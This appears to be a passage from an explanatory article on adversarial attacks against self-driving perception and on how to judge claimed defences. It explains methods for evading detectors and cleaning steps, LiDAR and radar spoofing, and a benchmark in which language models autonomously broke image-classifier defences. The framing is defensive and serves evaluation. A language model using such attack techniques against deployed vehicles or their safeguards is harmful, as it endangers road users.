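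The device also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If all 100 copies receive the same label, this shows with 99% confidence only that p is at least 0.955, so R is 0.85. Even if 100,000 copies all receive the same label, R rises only to about 1.96. Using 1,000 copies of each picture from a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would mean running the network 30,000 times a second. Noise with s = 0.5 also hides much of the detail in the picture, so the network makes more ordinary mistakes.

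Smoothing is more suitable where an attacker can alter a digital file only slightly and a slow answer is acceptable, as with some online image services. Its guarantee applies even to attacks that nobody has invented yet, which is an advantage over adversarial training. If a supplier advertises a smoothing certificate for a car's camera, the guarantee is valid but covers only changes much smaller than those a physical attacker would make.

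### Proofs against patches

To certify a network against stickers and posters, developers assume a limit on the area of a change instead of its strength. PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence for image classifiers that appears in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), provides this certification by covering parts of the picture. The attacker may put anything inside the patch, but the developers assume there is only one patch, no larger than a certain size.

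The software covers part of the picture with a blank square, runs the classifier on the result, and repeats this with the square in other positions. It chooses the positions so that the square will completely hide any patch of the assumed size at least once, wherever the patch is. If all the labels are the same, the software accepts that label, since at least one came from a picture with the patch hidden.

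If the labels disagree, the software takes each picture that received a minority label and adds a second square, trying it in every position. If the first square already hid the patch, the label stays the same wherever the second square goes. If the first square missed the patch, the second will hide it in at least one position, and a wrong label will change. The software therefore accepts a minority label only if it stays the same for every position of the second square, and otherwise uses the majority label.

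The guarantee applies only if the classifier labels the patch-free picture correctly under every possible pair of squares. If it does, no single patch of the assumed size can change the final answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that meet this condition. A picture cannot be certified if two squares can hide everything recognisable about the object.

The amount of computation depends on the assumed patch size. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch 32 pixels wide covers 2% of the area. A grid of six by six squares, each 64 pixels wide, is enough to hide such a patch in any position. The classifier has to run 36 times per picture even if there is no disagreement, or 1,080 times a second for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. To establish that one test picture has a certificate, the developers have to check 630 pairs of squares.

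If the patch can be up to 64 pixels wide, the 36 squares must be about 90 pixels wide. Each then hides 16% of the picture instead of 8%, so the classifier will fail the condition more often. Using more squares would let each one be smaller, but would take longer. A later method, PatchCURE, aims to improve certified robustness, ordinary accuracy and speed together, but a buyer should still ask for all three figures from the same configuration.

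Certified detection is less demanding, because the software only has to raise an alarm when a patch changes the answer. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* that earlier methods could not certify pictures that the classifier gets wrong, or pictures whose covered versions receive different labels. Their method, HiCert, extends the guarantee to many of these. An alarm may be as good as a correct answer for a photo service, which can refuse the picture, but the software in a car travelling at 50 km/h still has to decide whether to brake.

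Object detectors are harder to certify than classifiers because a blank square may hide the whole object. A distant stop sign 40 pixels wide disappears behind a square 64 pixels wide, and the detector then correctly reports no sign. Software that compares the covered versions cannot easily tell whether the square has hidden a real sign or removed a patch that made a phantom sign appear. DetectorGuard, a 2021 defence listed in the same survey, provides a proof for detectors, but only against patches that hide objects, so it does not cover patches that make a car brake for phantom ones.

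A certificate can also stop applying as a car approaches a patch. A patch that appears 30 pixels wide from 20 metres away appears 60 pixels wide from ten metres, so a certificate for patches of up to 32 pixels would no longer cover it. Even a small sticker can exceed the limit if it is close enough to the camera. Several of the attacks described earlier also violate the assumption of a single small patch. Eykholt's team put more than one sticker on the stop sign, and Lyu's team covered an entire car.

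### What to ask about a "certified" claim

If a supplier advertises a camera network with "60% certified robustness against patches of up to 2% of the image", a buyer should first ask what the supplier has proved. The guarantee may be that the label stays correct, that an alarm sounds whenever a patch changes the label, or only that the label stays the same, even if it was wrong to begin with. The buyer also needs to know the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures with and without the defence.

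The supplier should then convert the 2% into physical terms by calculating, for a particular lens, how wide a sticker can be at 50, 20 and 10 metres before it exceeds the limit. If the maximum width at the distance where the car has to start braking is smaller than an ordinary poster, the certificate does not cover an attacker with a poster. The supplier should also state whether the proof covers two stickers, patches of other shapes, and patches that make the network detect nonexistent objects as well as those that hide real ones.

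The 60% refers to a set of test pictures, and the other 40% may include the pictures that matter most. Small, distant signs are the most likely to disappear behind a blank square, and a fast car has to recognise signs from far away. A buyer should therefore ask for the certified accuracy at each distance and for each type of object. Certification also tends to succeed or fail on neighbouring camera pictures together, so a certificate for 60% of pictures does not mean the car will recognise 60% of signs in time.

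Developers used a patch-free copy of the scene and the correct label to check each test picture, but a car on the road has neither. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the separate problem of certifying a picture that may already contain a patch. Unless the supplier uses such a method, the certified accuracy is only an estimate of how often the guarantee will hold in similar scenes, and the car cannot check whether it holds for the current picture.

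The certificate also has to apply to the software in the product. Engineers often compress a network to fit a car's computer, which can change some of its answers. The supplier therefore has to repeat the calculation on the compressed version and after every update. If the method uses random noise, the supplier should state how many noisy copies of each picture the device processes and the resulting level of confidence. A certificate calculated with 100,000 copies in a data centre does not apply to a camera that has time to process only ten.

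Finally, a buyer should ask for results from ordinary attack tests just outside the certified limit, for example with patches twice the assumed width. The proof does not cover these patches, but the network may still resist many of them. If its accuracy falls sharply in these tests, an attacker can defeat the defence with a slightly larger sticker.

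## Screening inputs, and testing the screen against an informed attacker

Hardening a network requires retraining and reduces its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Screening leaves the network unchanged and adds separate software that rejects suspicious inputs or cleans every input before the network processes it. A carmaker can install a screen through an update, even for a network it bought from a supplier and cannot retrain. These advantages have attracted many researchers, but many published screens failed once attackers designed inputs to get past them.

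### Detecting, cleaning and comparing over time

A detector gives each input a score for how suspicious it is, and the device rejects inputs that score above a threshold. Some detectors are neural networks trained on both ordinary and attacked pictures. Others are statistical tests for patterns that are rare in ordinary pictures.

Cleaning accepts every input but changes it to try to destroy the attacker's pattern while preserving the stop sign. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and reducing the number of brightness levels erases small differences. More elaborate methods use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, to replace the input with a similar but more typical picture. One kind, a diffusion model, removes noise from a picture in small steps. The software first adds random noise to drown out the attacker's pattern, and the model then removes the noise,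 which may remove the pattern too. If this takes 50 steps per picture, cleaning the output of a camera that takes 30 pictures a second requires running the model 1,500 times a second.

These methods work better against faint changes than against stickers. PixelDefend, a generative method from 2018, searches only for replacement images that differ slightly from the input, so it cannot turn a black sticker back into part of a red sign. Smoothing and compression also did little against the whole-car camouflage.

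Software can also compare successive pictures, since real objects rarely appear or change size suddenly. One of the checks on drones that follow people worked this way, but the redesigned umbrella patterns almost always evaded it.

### A detector for self-driving software

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, February 2026) combines comparison over time with comparison between cameras. The team first used the CARLA simulator to simulate three attacks on the camera pictures of two driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser. One attack blurred the pictures, as sound waves can by disturbing the motion sensors in a camera's image stabiliser. Another added coloured stripes, as electromagnetic interference can. The third made faint digital changes that cause object detectors to report objects that are not there. The attacker could not query the driving programs or read their weights.

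The simulator's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100. When the team blurred every picture, the car hit something 11 times, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route, for a score of 0.13. Blurring only every eleventh picture, about two a second, still reduced the score to 36. Interfuser, which has an extra safety controller, scored 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Constant blurring reduced this to 1.5.

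Other results were erratic. Medium-strength stripes on every fourth picture left Transfuser's score at 100, but the same stripes on every eleventh picture cut it to 21.6. The team used one route of 1,130 metres, and small differences in timing can change what traffic a simulated car meets. The study shows that such attacks can cause crashes, but its scores are not a reliable measure of how often they would.

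The detector processes pictures from three cameras with overlapping views, along with the pictures they took a twentieth of a second earlier. It labels the newer set as clean or as one of the three attacks. The team trained it on 11,210 examples from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 from another, of which 1,780 were clean. The detector labelled every test example correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per example on a graphics card. An earlier detector, with about 20 times as many parameters, was right 98.1% of the time.

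The new detector's perfect score is less impressive because the test used the same three attacks as the training data. The team also tried statistical methods that are not trained on particular attacks, and these reliably recognised only the blur. The new detector may therefore have learned what these particular stripes and faint changes look like, and could miss a fourth kind of attack.

Sahu and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the detector. They argue that evading the detector with sound or electromagnetic interference would require very precise signals in a noisy environment. This is plausible for the blur and the stripes. But an attacker who can make faint digital changes already controls individual pixel values, and could choose them to mislead both the detector and the driving program. Earlier detectors did badly against such attackers.

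### How a weak defence can look strong

Most tests of a defence use attacks that follow the gradient. If a screen makes the gradient useless, these attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this effect "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and described three causes.

Rounding produces a gradient that is zero or wrong. The simple stop-sign detector described earlier multiplies 10,000 values by weights of +0.01 or −0.01. If its developers add a cleaning step that rounds each value to the nearest 0.1, a tiny change to a value almost never changes the rounded result, so the gradient is zero for every value. A gradient attack then has no direction to follow, and a tester would record that the attack failed on every picture.

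Rounding defeats the test, but the original attack still works. If the attacker shifts each value by 0.01 in the harmful direction, about one value in ten crosses a rounding boundary and jumps by 0.1. These 1,000 jumps change the total by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0, the same as without rounding. The score of an empty street again rises from −0.5 to +0.5, and the detector reports a stop sign.

To find the direction despite the rounding, the attacker can use the fact that a cleaning step must leave ordinary pictures almost unchanged. If C(x) is the cleaned version of input x, then C(x) ≈ x, and a small change to x changes C(x) by about the same amount on average. The attacker therefore runs the complete system to get its answer, but ignores the cleaning step when calculating the gradient:

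gradient of L(C(x), y) with respect to x ≈ gradient of L(z, y) with respect to z, at z = C(x).

This is an approximation, but its errors tend to average out over many steps. Athalye and colleagues call the method "backward pass differentiable approximation". If the cleaning step changes pictures more, the attacker can replace it with a smooth function that behaves similarly.

Resizing each picture by a random amount can also hinder an attacker, because a gradient calculated for one size may be wrong for the next. The attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random sizes, just as the makers of the 3D-printed turtle averaged over viewpoints.

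Gradients also become useless when a defence runs a network many times in succession, because each run multiplies the gradient. If each of 50 runs halves or doubles the gradient, it ends up about 10¹⁵ times smaller or larger. The attacker can avoid calculating through all these runs, for example by using the same approximation as for rounding. Cleaning with a diffusion model adds random noise and runs a network many times, so a failed gradient attack on such a system is particularly weak evidence that the defence works.

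### How many defences fell in 2018

Athalye's team tested these techniques on defences accepted for that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The table shows four of these defences. Their inventors tested them on different pictures and with different limits on the size of the change, so the figures can be compared only within each row.

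| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as its inventors reported it | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding each brightness value as a row of zeros and ones | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding the picture | Over 60% | 1% or less |
| Resizing and padding the picture at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Replacing the picture with a more typical one (PixelDefend) | 46% | 9% |

The inventors of random resizing had called an attack on a larger range of sizes "computationally impossible". The new attack averaged over that range and succeeded, even though it counted as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong answer ten times out of ten.

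Accuracy also fell to 0% for a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and to 5% for one that measures how far an input is from its neighbours. The attack succeeded in only 45% of cases against a method that rebuilds handwritten digits with a generative model. In total, Athalye's team defeated six defences more or less completely and one partly.

Wired reported that seven of eleven defences were broken, while versions of the paper give seven of eight or seven of nine, referring to the same seven defences. Wired counted every accepted paper about defending against such attacks or detecting them. The researchers left out three, two because they offered proofs and one because it claimed protection only against black-box attacks, which leaves eight. They also examined a ninth defence, a form of training on attacked pictures, and could not reduce its accuracy below what its inventors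 had claimed. Ordinary adversarial training also largely withstood the attacks.

Hardening a network and screening its inputs can interfere with each other. The developers who recoded brightness values had also trained a network on attacked pictures, a method called adversarial training, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved on its own. The recoding had weakened the attacks used in training, so the network never learned to resist strong ones. A supplier who sells both defences as layers of protection should test them together.

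### Detectors and the attackers who knew about them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge: unaware of the detector, fully informed about it, or aware of the method without access to the trained detector. The detectors failed even though detecting an attack seems easier than resisting it, since a detector need not work out what the picture shows.

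Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attacker unaware of them, partly because the inventors had tested them with weak attacks. Against a fully informed attacker, five of the ten added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as handwritten digits. The attacks also worked without access to the trained detector, because an attacker could train a similar one and craft attacks against it that also fooled the original.

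One of the detectors was a second neural network that caught 98% of an unaware attacker's altered digits. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single network with one additional label, "attack". They calculated the score for this label as

(detector output + 1) × highest score for any ordinary label,

where a positive detector output means an alarm. If the highest ordinary score is 8 and the detector output is +0.5, "attack" scores 12 and wins. If the output is −0.5, it scores only 4. An ordinary gradient attack on the combined network, aimed at a particular wrong digit, therefore has to mislead the classifier and avoid the alarm at the same time. It succeeded every time, with changes only about an eighth larger than the classifier alone required.

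Adding a detector often achieves little. If the detector is itself a neural network, it has the same weakness as the network it protects, and the attacker can use one gradient calculation against both. The designers of these detectors assumed that adversarial examples differ from ordinary pictures in some basic way, but the differences they found were often specific to the attacks they had tried.

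By 2020 researchers routinely tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, but these tests could still miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the inventors had tried adaptive attacks on them. No single method would have beaten all thirteen, and an inventor's own attack may fail because it is poorly suited to the defence. Inventors who want their defence to work also have little incentive to keep improving the attack. Battista Biggio told Wired in 2018 that "people tend to trust each other in machine learning", whereas security researchers start from suspicion.

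The record since then is no more reassuring. Carlini writes in *yet another broken defense* that he has broken more than 30 published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones. Given this record, a new screen tested only by its inventors deserves little trust. The record does not prove that screening can never work, because researchers choose to attack defences that look breakable.

A screen could still be useful against a copycat who downloads a published pattern and prints it unchanged. Even an informed attacker has less freedom in a physical attack, because the pattern has to mislead the network, evade the detector and keep working as distance and light change. A carmaker could therefore reasonably install a cheap detector, as long as it does not count on the detector to stop someone who has bought the same car to experiment on.

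### Whether language models can do the attacking

Expert attackers are scarce, so most defences never face one. If software could do their work, any supplier could run a serious test, but any criminal could also mount a serious attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models do this work unaided. Each model received a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and had to write and run a program that altered the pictures within a fixed limit. An attack counted as successful if it reduced the defence's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

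The test contains 51 defences as researchers released them and 24 that experts had rewritten as exercises for students. The exercises use real defences too, but their code is short and clear. The table includes the newest published scores, from the July 2025 conference version of the paper by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Researchers' own code broken |
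|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several models combined | 87% | 37% |

More capable models have appeared since, so today's figures are probably higher.

The defences that survived were not necessarily strong. In the March 2025 version of the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22 of them, and broke 11. When a defence obfuscated its gradients, the model never found the remedy. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a programming library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

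These results partly contradict the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, although a language model that rewrites its program for each defence does the kind of tuning they considered essential. In the March tests, an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At that price, a supplier has no good excuse for skipping the test, but because the attacks had a low success rate on real code, passing it is only weak evidence that a defence is secure.

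Testing is becoming harder for systems that follow text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that robustness to small changes in pictures remains largely unsolved after a decade, even though the problem is comparatively simple because the limit on the change is clear, the gradient shows where to search, and a wrong label is easy to recognise. With language models, attackers can write anything, gradients are much less effective for choosing words, and people still find better attacks than programs do. Testers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that model can make mistakes or be attacked itself. Companies also update their models without notice, so a result may not apply a month later.

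Testing a car that reads signs avoids one of these difficulties, because a tester can check whether the car turned into a crowd. Finding the worst sign is still hard. If a hundred phrases fail to mislead the car, another may still work, and testers can't rely on gradients to find it.

### What false alarms cost

A detector needs a far lower error rate on ordinary pictures than on attacks, because nearly all the pictures it checks are ordinary. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary pictures would raise 108 false alarms an hour, or one every 33 seconds. To limit false alarms to one in 100 hours, it could wrongly flag only one ordinary picture in 10.8 million.

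If a car met one attack in every 10,000 hours of driving and the detector caught every attack, it would still raise about 1.08 million false alarms for each real one. Neither the car's software nor a person could rely on such alarms. *AD²*'s perfect score does not rule out a similar problem, because zero errors on 1,780 clean examples are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.17%, or 180 false alarms an hour at 30 pictures a second. Showing with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 100 hours would take about 300 hours of clean driving without a false alarm.

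Some detectors are far worse. When Carlini and Wagner tried the second-network approach on small colour photographs, it caught 70% of attacks only by also rejecting 40% of ordinary pictures.

Waiting for several suspicious pictures in a row reduces false alarms, but by much less if errors cluster. If errors were independent, requiring three would cut the 108 false alarms an hour to about one every 9,000 hours. But a low sun or an unusual lorry can confuse the detector for a whole second, or 30 pictures. If errors come in runs of that length, the detector makes 3.6 runs an hour, and each still triggers an alarm. Waiting for more than 30 pictures would remove these alarms, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in the second that takes.

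Collecting more training images helps prevent false alarms from familiar causes, but new causes keep appearing on the road. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the underlying difficulty as distinguishing attacks from real scenes that are new to the system. A detector may rate a child in a patterned costume as more suspicious than a carefully designed sticker, and rejecting the image of the child could be more dangerous than accepting it.

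### How to judge a claimed defence

A buyer can use the following procedure for a screen, a hardened network or both combined. Much of it follows the advice of Athalye and colleagues.

1. Ask for a specific claim that somebody could disprove. It should state what the attacker can change and by how much, what the attacker knows, and what counts as a failure. "Resists adversarial attacks" is too vague to test. "Detects at least 90% of stop signs from 30 metres when a sticker covers up to a tenth of the sign and the attacker knows the whole system" is specific enough. The attacker should at least know the network's design and training method and be able to query it. A limit on the attacker's computing time makes a claim look better without making the product safer.

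2. Have someone other than the developers design an attack on the complete system, including the screen. If the developers then change the defence, the attacker needs another chance. The tester should count a picture as safe only if every attack on it fails. If two attacks each defeat 40 pictures out of 100, reporting them separately suggests 60% accuracy, but if they defeat different pictures, only 20% are safe.

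3. Increase the permitted change until accuracy falls to zero. With no limit at all, an attacker could replace the picture of a stop sign with an ordinary picture of an empty street, which should not trigger any detector. If the attack still fails at that point, the attack is faulty, and its failures at smaller limits mean nothing.

4. Check for obfuscated gradients. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and a white-box attack should do better than a black-box one. Trying 100,000 random changes to a picture should not reveal errors that the gradient attack missed. The recoding defence from 2018 failed one of these checks in its inventors' own results: their white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while examples transferred from another network reduced it to 67%.

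5. Obtain code and a trained network that actually run. When Carlini's team collected 211 papers on defences with public code, they managed to reproduce only 46 after a few hours of work on each. A commercial supplier may refuse to publish its code, but it can give an independent tester access under a confidentiality agreement.

6. Measure the cost on long recordings of ordinary use. The supplier should report false alarms per hour instead of errors per picture, the time from the start of an attack to the alarm, and the accuracy lost when the device cleans pictures that nobody has attacked. All these figures must come from the same settings as the protection figures, because a lower alarm threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more ordinary pictures.

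## Checking one sensor against another

A screen works from the same pictures the attacker altered, but a second kind of sensor can give the car separate evidence. LiDAR uses laser pulses and radar uses radio waves. Neither depends on the colours of a sticker, so it seems they should expose an attack on the camera.

Comparing sensors can expose some attacks. If an attacker projects an image of a pedestrian onto the road, LiDAR would measure a flat surface there. The camouflage that hid an Audi from camera-based neural networks would not stop the car's body from reflecting LiDAR pulses. But LiDAR can detect a road sign and normally cannot read it, so if stickers make the camera mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, no other sensor contradicts the camera. Attackers can also mislead LiDAR and radar directly.

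### How LiDAR and radar measure distance

If a LiDAR's pulse returns after a time t, having travelled to the object and back at the speed of light c, then

distance = c · t / 2.

A LiDAR pulse reflected from a pedestrian 30 metres away returns after 200 billionths of a second. If someone else's pulse arrives after 100 billionths, the sensor records an object at 15 metres. The sensor repeats this measurement in many directions and combines the results into a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surfaces around the car. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that the receiver cannot distinguish an attacker's light from a real echo if the light arrives while the sensor is waiting for an echo.

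Sending false signals to a sensor is called spoofing. Enough false points in the right places make a phantom object. To hide a real object, the attacker has to overpower its echoes with stronger pulses, which moves the object's points elsewhere or scatters them.

Car radars typically send a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is already sending a higher frequency. If the frequency rises at a rate S and the difference between the two is f, then

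distance = c · f / (2S).

If a radar's frequency rises by 20 megahertz per microsecond, an echo from 30 metres away differs by four megahertz from the wave the radar is sending when the echo arrives, and the radar calculates the distance from that difference. Radar also measures speed, because an object's movement changes the frequency of its echo. An attacker who transmits an imitation of the wave can change the apparent distance or speed.

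Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*. Some created phantom obstacles on radar, and others made real vehicles disappear. Their table lists 17 studies of cameras, 17 of LiDAR and only seven of radar, so radar's better record may partly reflect how few researchers have attacked it. Radar works well in fog and rain, but it produces a much coarser picture than a camera or LiDAR, so it can confirm less about an object's shape.

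### Old and new LiDARs

The first LiDAR attack, in 2015, recorded the sensor's pulses and replayed them. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes how later researchers learned to place false points very close to the victim's car. The original method could not do this, because a replayed pulse always arrives later than an echo from the attacker's position would, so it appears to come from farther away.

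In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues combined spoofing with an adversarial example. They tested their laser on a Velodyne VLP-16, an older LiDAR that fires its pulses in a fixed order. Since they could add only a few dozen points, they used full knowledge of the detection network to work out which arrangement of points it would mistake for an object. According to a later account, 60 points were enough.

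That account, *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), also notes that earlier studies assumed an attacker could place points in an exact, chosen pattern, but none had shown how precisely a real laser could do it. Sato's team built a better device and added more than 6,000 points to the VLP-16's point cloud, in the shapes of a car, a person and even letters. With that many points, an attacker no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the network. But of the nine LiDARs they tested, the VLP-16 was the only one on which they could draw a chosen pattern.

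Two features of newer LiDARs make this harder. Timing randomisation varies when the sensor fires, so an attacker cannot predict where a false pulse will create a point. With pulse fingerprinting, a form of pulse coding, the sensor appears to send pulses in pairs with a varying gap, and accepts only echoes with the same gap. Manufacturers introduced both features to prevent interference between neighbouring LiDARs, not to stop attackers.

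An attacker can hide objects without precise timing by flooding the LiDAR with pulses, so that almost every measurement in that direction gives a random distance and the shapes of real objects disappear. Researchers concealed five cars from a newer LiDAR this way, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*. Timing randomisation did not prevent it, so a LiDAR that resists phantom pedestrians well may still be easy to blind. Fingerprinting reduced the attack's success rate to 2.1%.

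### Tests at 60 km/h

Those experiments took place at short range. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack would still work on a fast car. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof along a closed road, towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. A roadside device tracked the LiDAR and attacked it from up to 110 metres away. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, with runs without an attack for comparison.

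| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting, no attack | No fingerprinting, attack | Fingerprinting, no attack | Fingerprinting, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

Braking from 60 km/h takes about 20 metres, and the car travels another eight metres if its software needs half a second to react, so it has to detect the pedestrian from about 28 metres away. Without fingerprinting, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was too close to stop in time.

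The results with fingerprinting are harder to interpret. The adapted attack clearly worked beyond 30 metres, but between 20 and 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. The researchers say the attack succeeded less often at short range mainly because their device sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light, so a better device might succeed more often. The two tests also used different LiDARs and detection networks, so the table does not isolate the effect of fingerprinting.

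The comparison is clearer in a stationary test. On two LiDARs with fingerprinting, the original flooding attack removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area, while the adapted attack removed 96% and 100%. On a third, the original attack was enough. A LiDAR has to tolerate small timing errors in its own echoes, so some false pulses match the expected gap by chance, and the third model probably tolerates larger errors than the others. A buyer who sees "pulse fingerprinting" on a data sheet therefore still needs to ask how strict the check is and who has tested attacks on it.

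In a separate experiment, the team let Autoware, an open-source driving program, control a vehicle that detected obstacles with only an older LiDAR. The vehicle stopped seven metres before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h under attack. When the team created a phantom wall, the vehicle braked to a stop from 15 km/h and stayed stopped as long as the attack lasted.

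These experiments show that both kinds of attack can mislead a complete vehicle, but no experiment combined high speed, a newer LiDAR and self-driving software. The researchers warned companies before publication and acknowledged that robotaxis may have countermeasures. The parts for the attack device cost about $2,300, not counting more expensive laboratory instruments, and experts had to design it.

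### Better LiDARs

Fingerprints could be more complicated, but longer codes need more pulses and therefore more laser power, which could harm people's eyes. If the manufacturer weakens each pulse to compensate, the LiDAR's range falls. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* proposes a chip that chooses new random parameters for every shot. The paper's threat model rightly assumes that the attacker may know how the defence works but cannot predict the parameters.

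Flooding a LiDAR fills part of the point cloud with random points, which Sato and colleagues think software could easily recognise. The car could then detect that the LiDAR is unreliable in that direction, but not whether a pedestrian is standing there. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) tries to recover the missing scene by analysing the full light signal instead of only the distances that the LiDAR calculates from it. A network may also reconstruct the scene incorrectly, so it needs the same adaptive tests as a screen.

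Authenticating pulses may not protect a LiDAR from a false signal that does not arrive as light. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether electromagnetic interference could alter a LiDAR's output. Adding a second LiDAR is also complicated because, as Sato and colleagues point out, LiDARs interfere with each other when they scan the same area. Probably only one LiDAR, therefore, covers each part of a car's surroundings.

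### Mirrors, tape and scratches

An attacker can mislead a LiDAR without sending any signal. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, use ordinary mirrors. A LiDAR calculates positions as if light travels in a straight line, so when a pulse bounces off a mirror, hits a wall and returns the same way, the sensor places the wall behind the mirror. If the mirror reflects the pulse into empty space, nothing returns and the mirror may go undetected. Fingerprinting does not help, because the echo is the LiDAR's own pulse. A camera may be misled too, since it also records a reflection.

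In August 2026 researchers from Munich presented a "perspective-shift attack", in which someone with physical access to the car puts a particular kind of tape over its LiDAR or camera. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, points out that both sensors are accessible from outside and that owners rarely check them for tape. His short summary gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how dangerous the attack would be on the road. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar weakness in cameras, in which physical damage to the optics makes software misjudge distance.

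Comparing sensors is useful if the attacker has altered only one of them, but somebody who can put tape on the LiDAR can usually reach the camera as well. A robotaxi company could check its cars more reliably by parking each one in front of a target at a known distance before every shift. That would also find sensors that a minor collision had knocked out of position. A private owner is unlikely to do this, and the check would not reveal tape that somebody adds later.

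### Early and late fusion

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one description of the scene. In early fusion, software combines raw or lightly processed data before a network detects objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detection software, and another program merges the resulting lists of objects.

Early fusion can make better use of weak evidence. At night, a dim shape in the camera picture and a few LiDAR points may each be too weak to indicate a pedestrian, but together they may be enough. But false data from one sensor also enters the calculation for the whole scene, where engineers may find it hard to trace.

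Late fusion is easier to inspect, because engineers can see which sensor reported what. The software has to decide whether two reports refer to the same object. As Khan and colleagues describe it, the software converts the LiDAR's three-dimensional box into a flat box in the camera picture and compares the two:

overlap = area that both boxes cover / total area that they cover together.

A system that combines two sensors can compare the boxes each one draws around the objects it detects. It treats two boxes as one object if their overlap, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, exceeds a threshold. Two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, have an overlap of (2/3) / (4/3), or 0.5. The threshold has to allow for such differences because real sensors never agree perfectly. An attacker can exploit this tolerance because a phantom object needs to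 match the other sensor's report only approximately.

### Why voting protects against only some attackers

Once the software has matched the reports, it needs a rule for objects that only one sensor reports. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 1% of real objects and report an object in 1% of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent. If the car requires both sensors to report an object, the false-report rate falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But the car then misses an object whenever either sensor misses it, which happens in 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, of cases. If the car accepts a report from either sensor, it misses only 0.01% of objects but falsely reports one in 1.99% of empty scenes.

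These rules differ much more when there is an attacker. The table adds a third rule, which requires two of three sensors to agree, and shows what happens when an attacker fully controls one sensor.

| Rule | Misses, no attack | Misses, one sensor blinded | False reports, no attack | False reports, one sensor spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 1.99% | 100% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Either is enough | 0.01% | 1% | 1.99% | 100% |
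| Two out of three | 0.03% | 1.99% | 0.03% | 1.99% |

If a vehicle requires both sensors to detect an object, an attacker can hide a pedestrian by blinding one of them, whereas if detection by either sensor is enough, spoofing one can create a phantom object. The better rule therefore depends on which error would be more dangerous, but an attacker who knows the rule can cause the error it doesn't prevent.

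Requiring two out of three sensors to agree works best when all three can identify an object equally well, which is true of few objects. Radar may not distinguish a pedestrian from a nearby metal post, and only the camera can read most signs. Designers therefore give the sensors different weights for different objects. If the camera's reading decides what a sign says, an attacker only has to mislead the camera.

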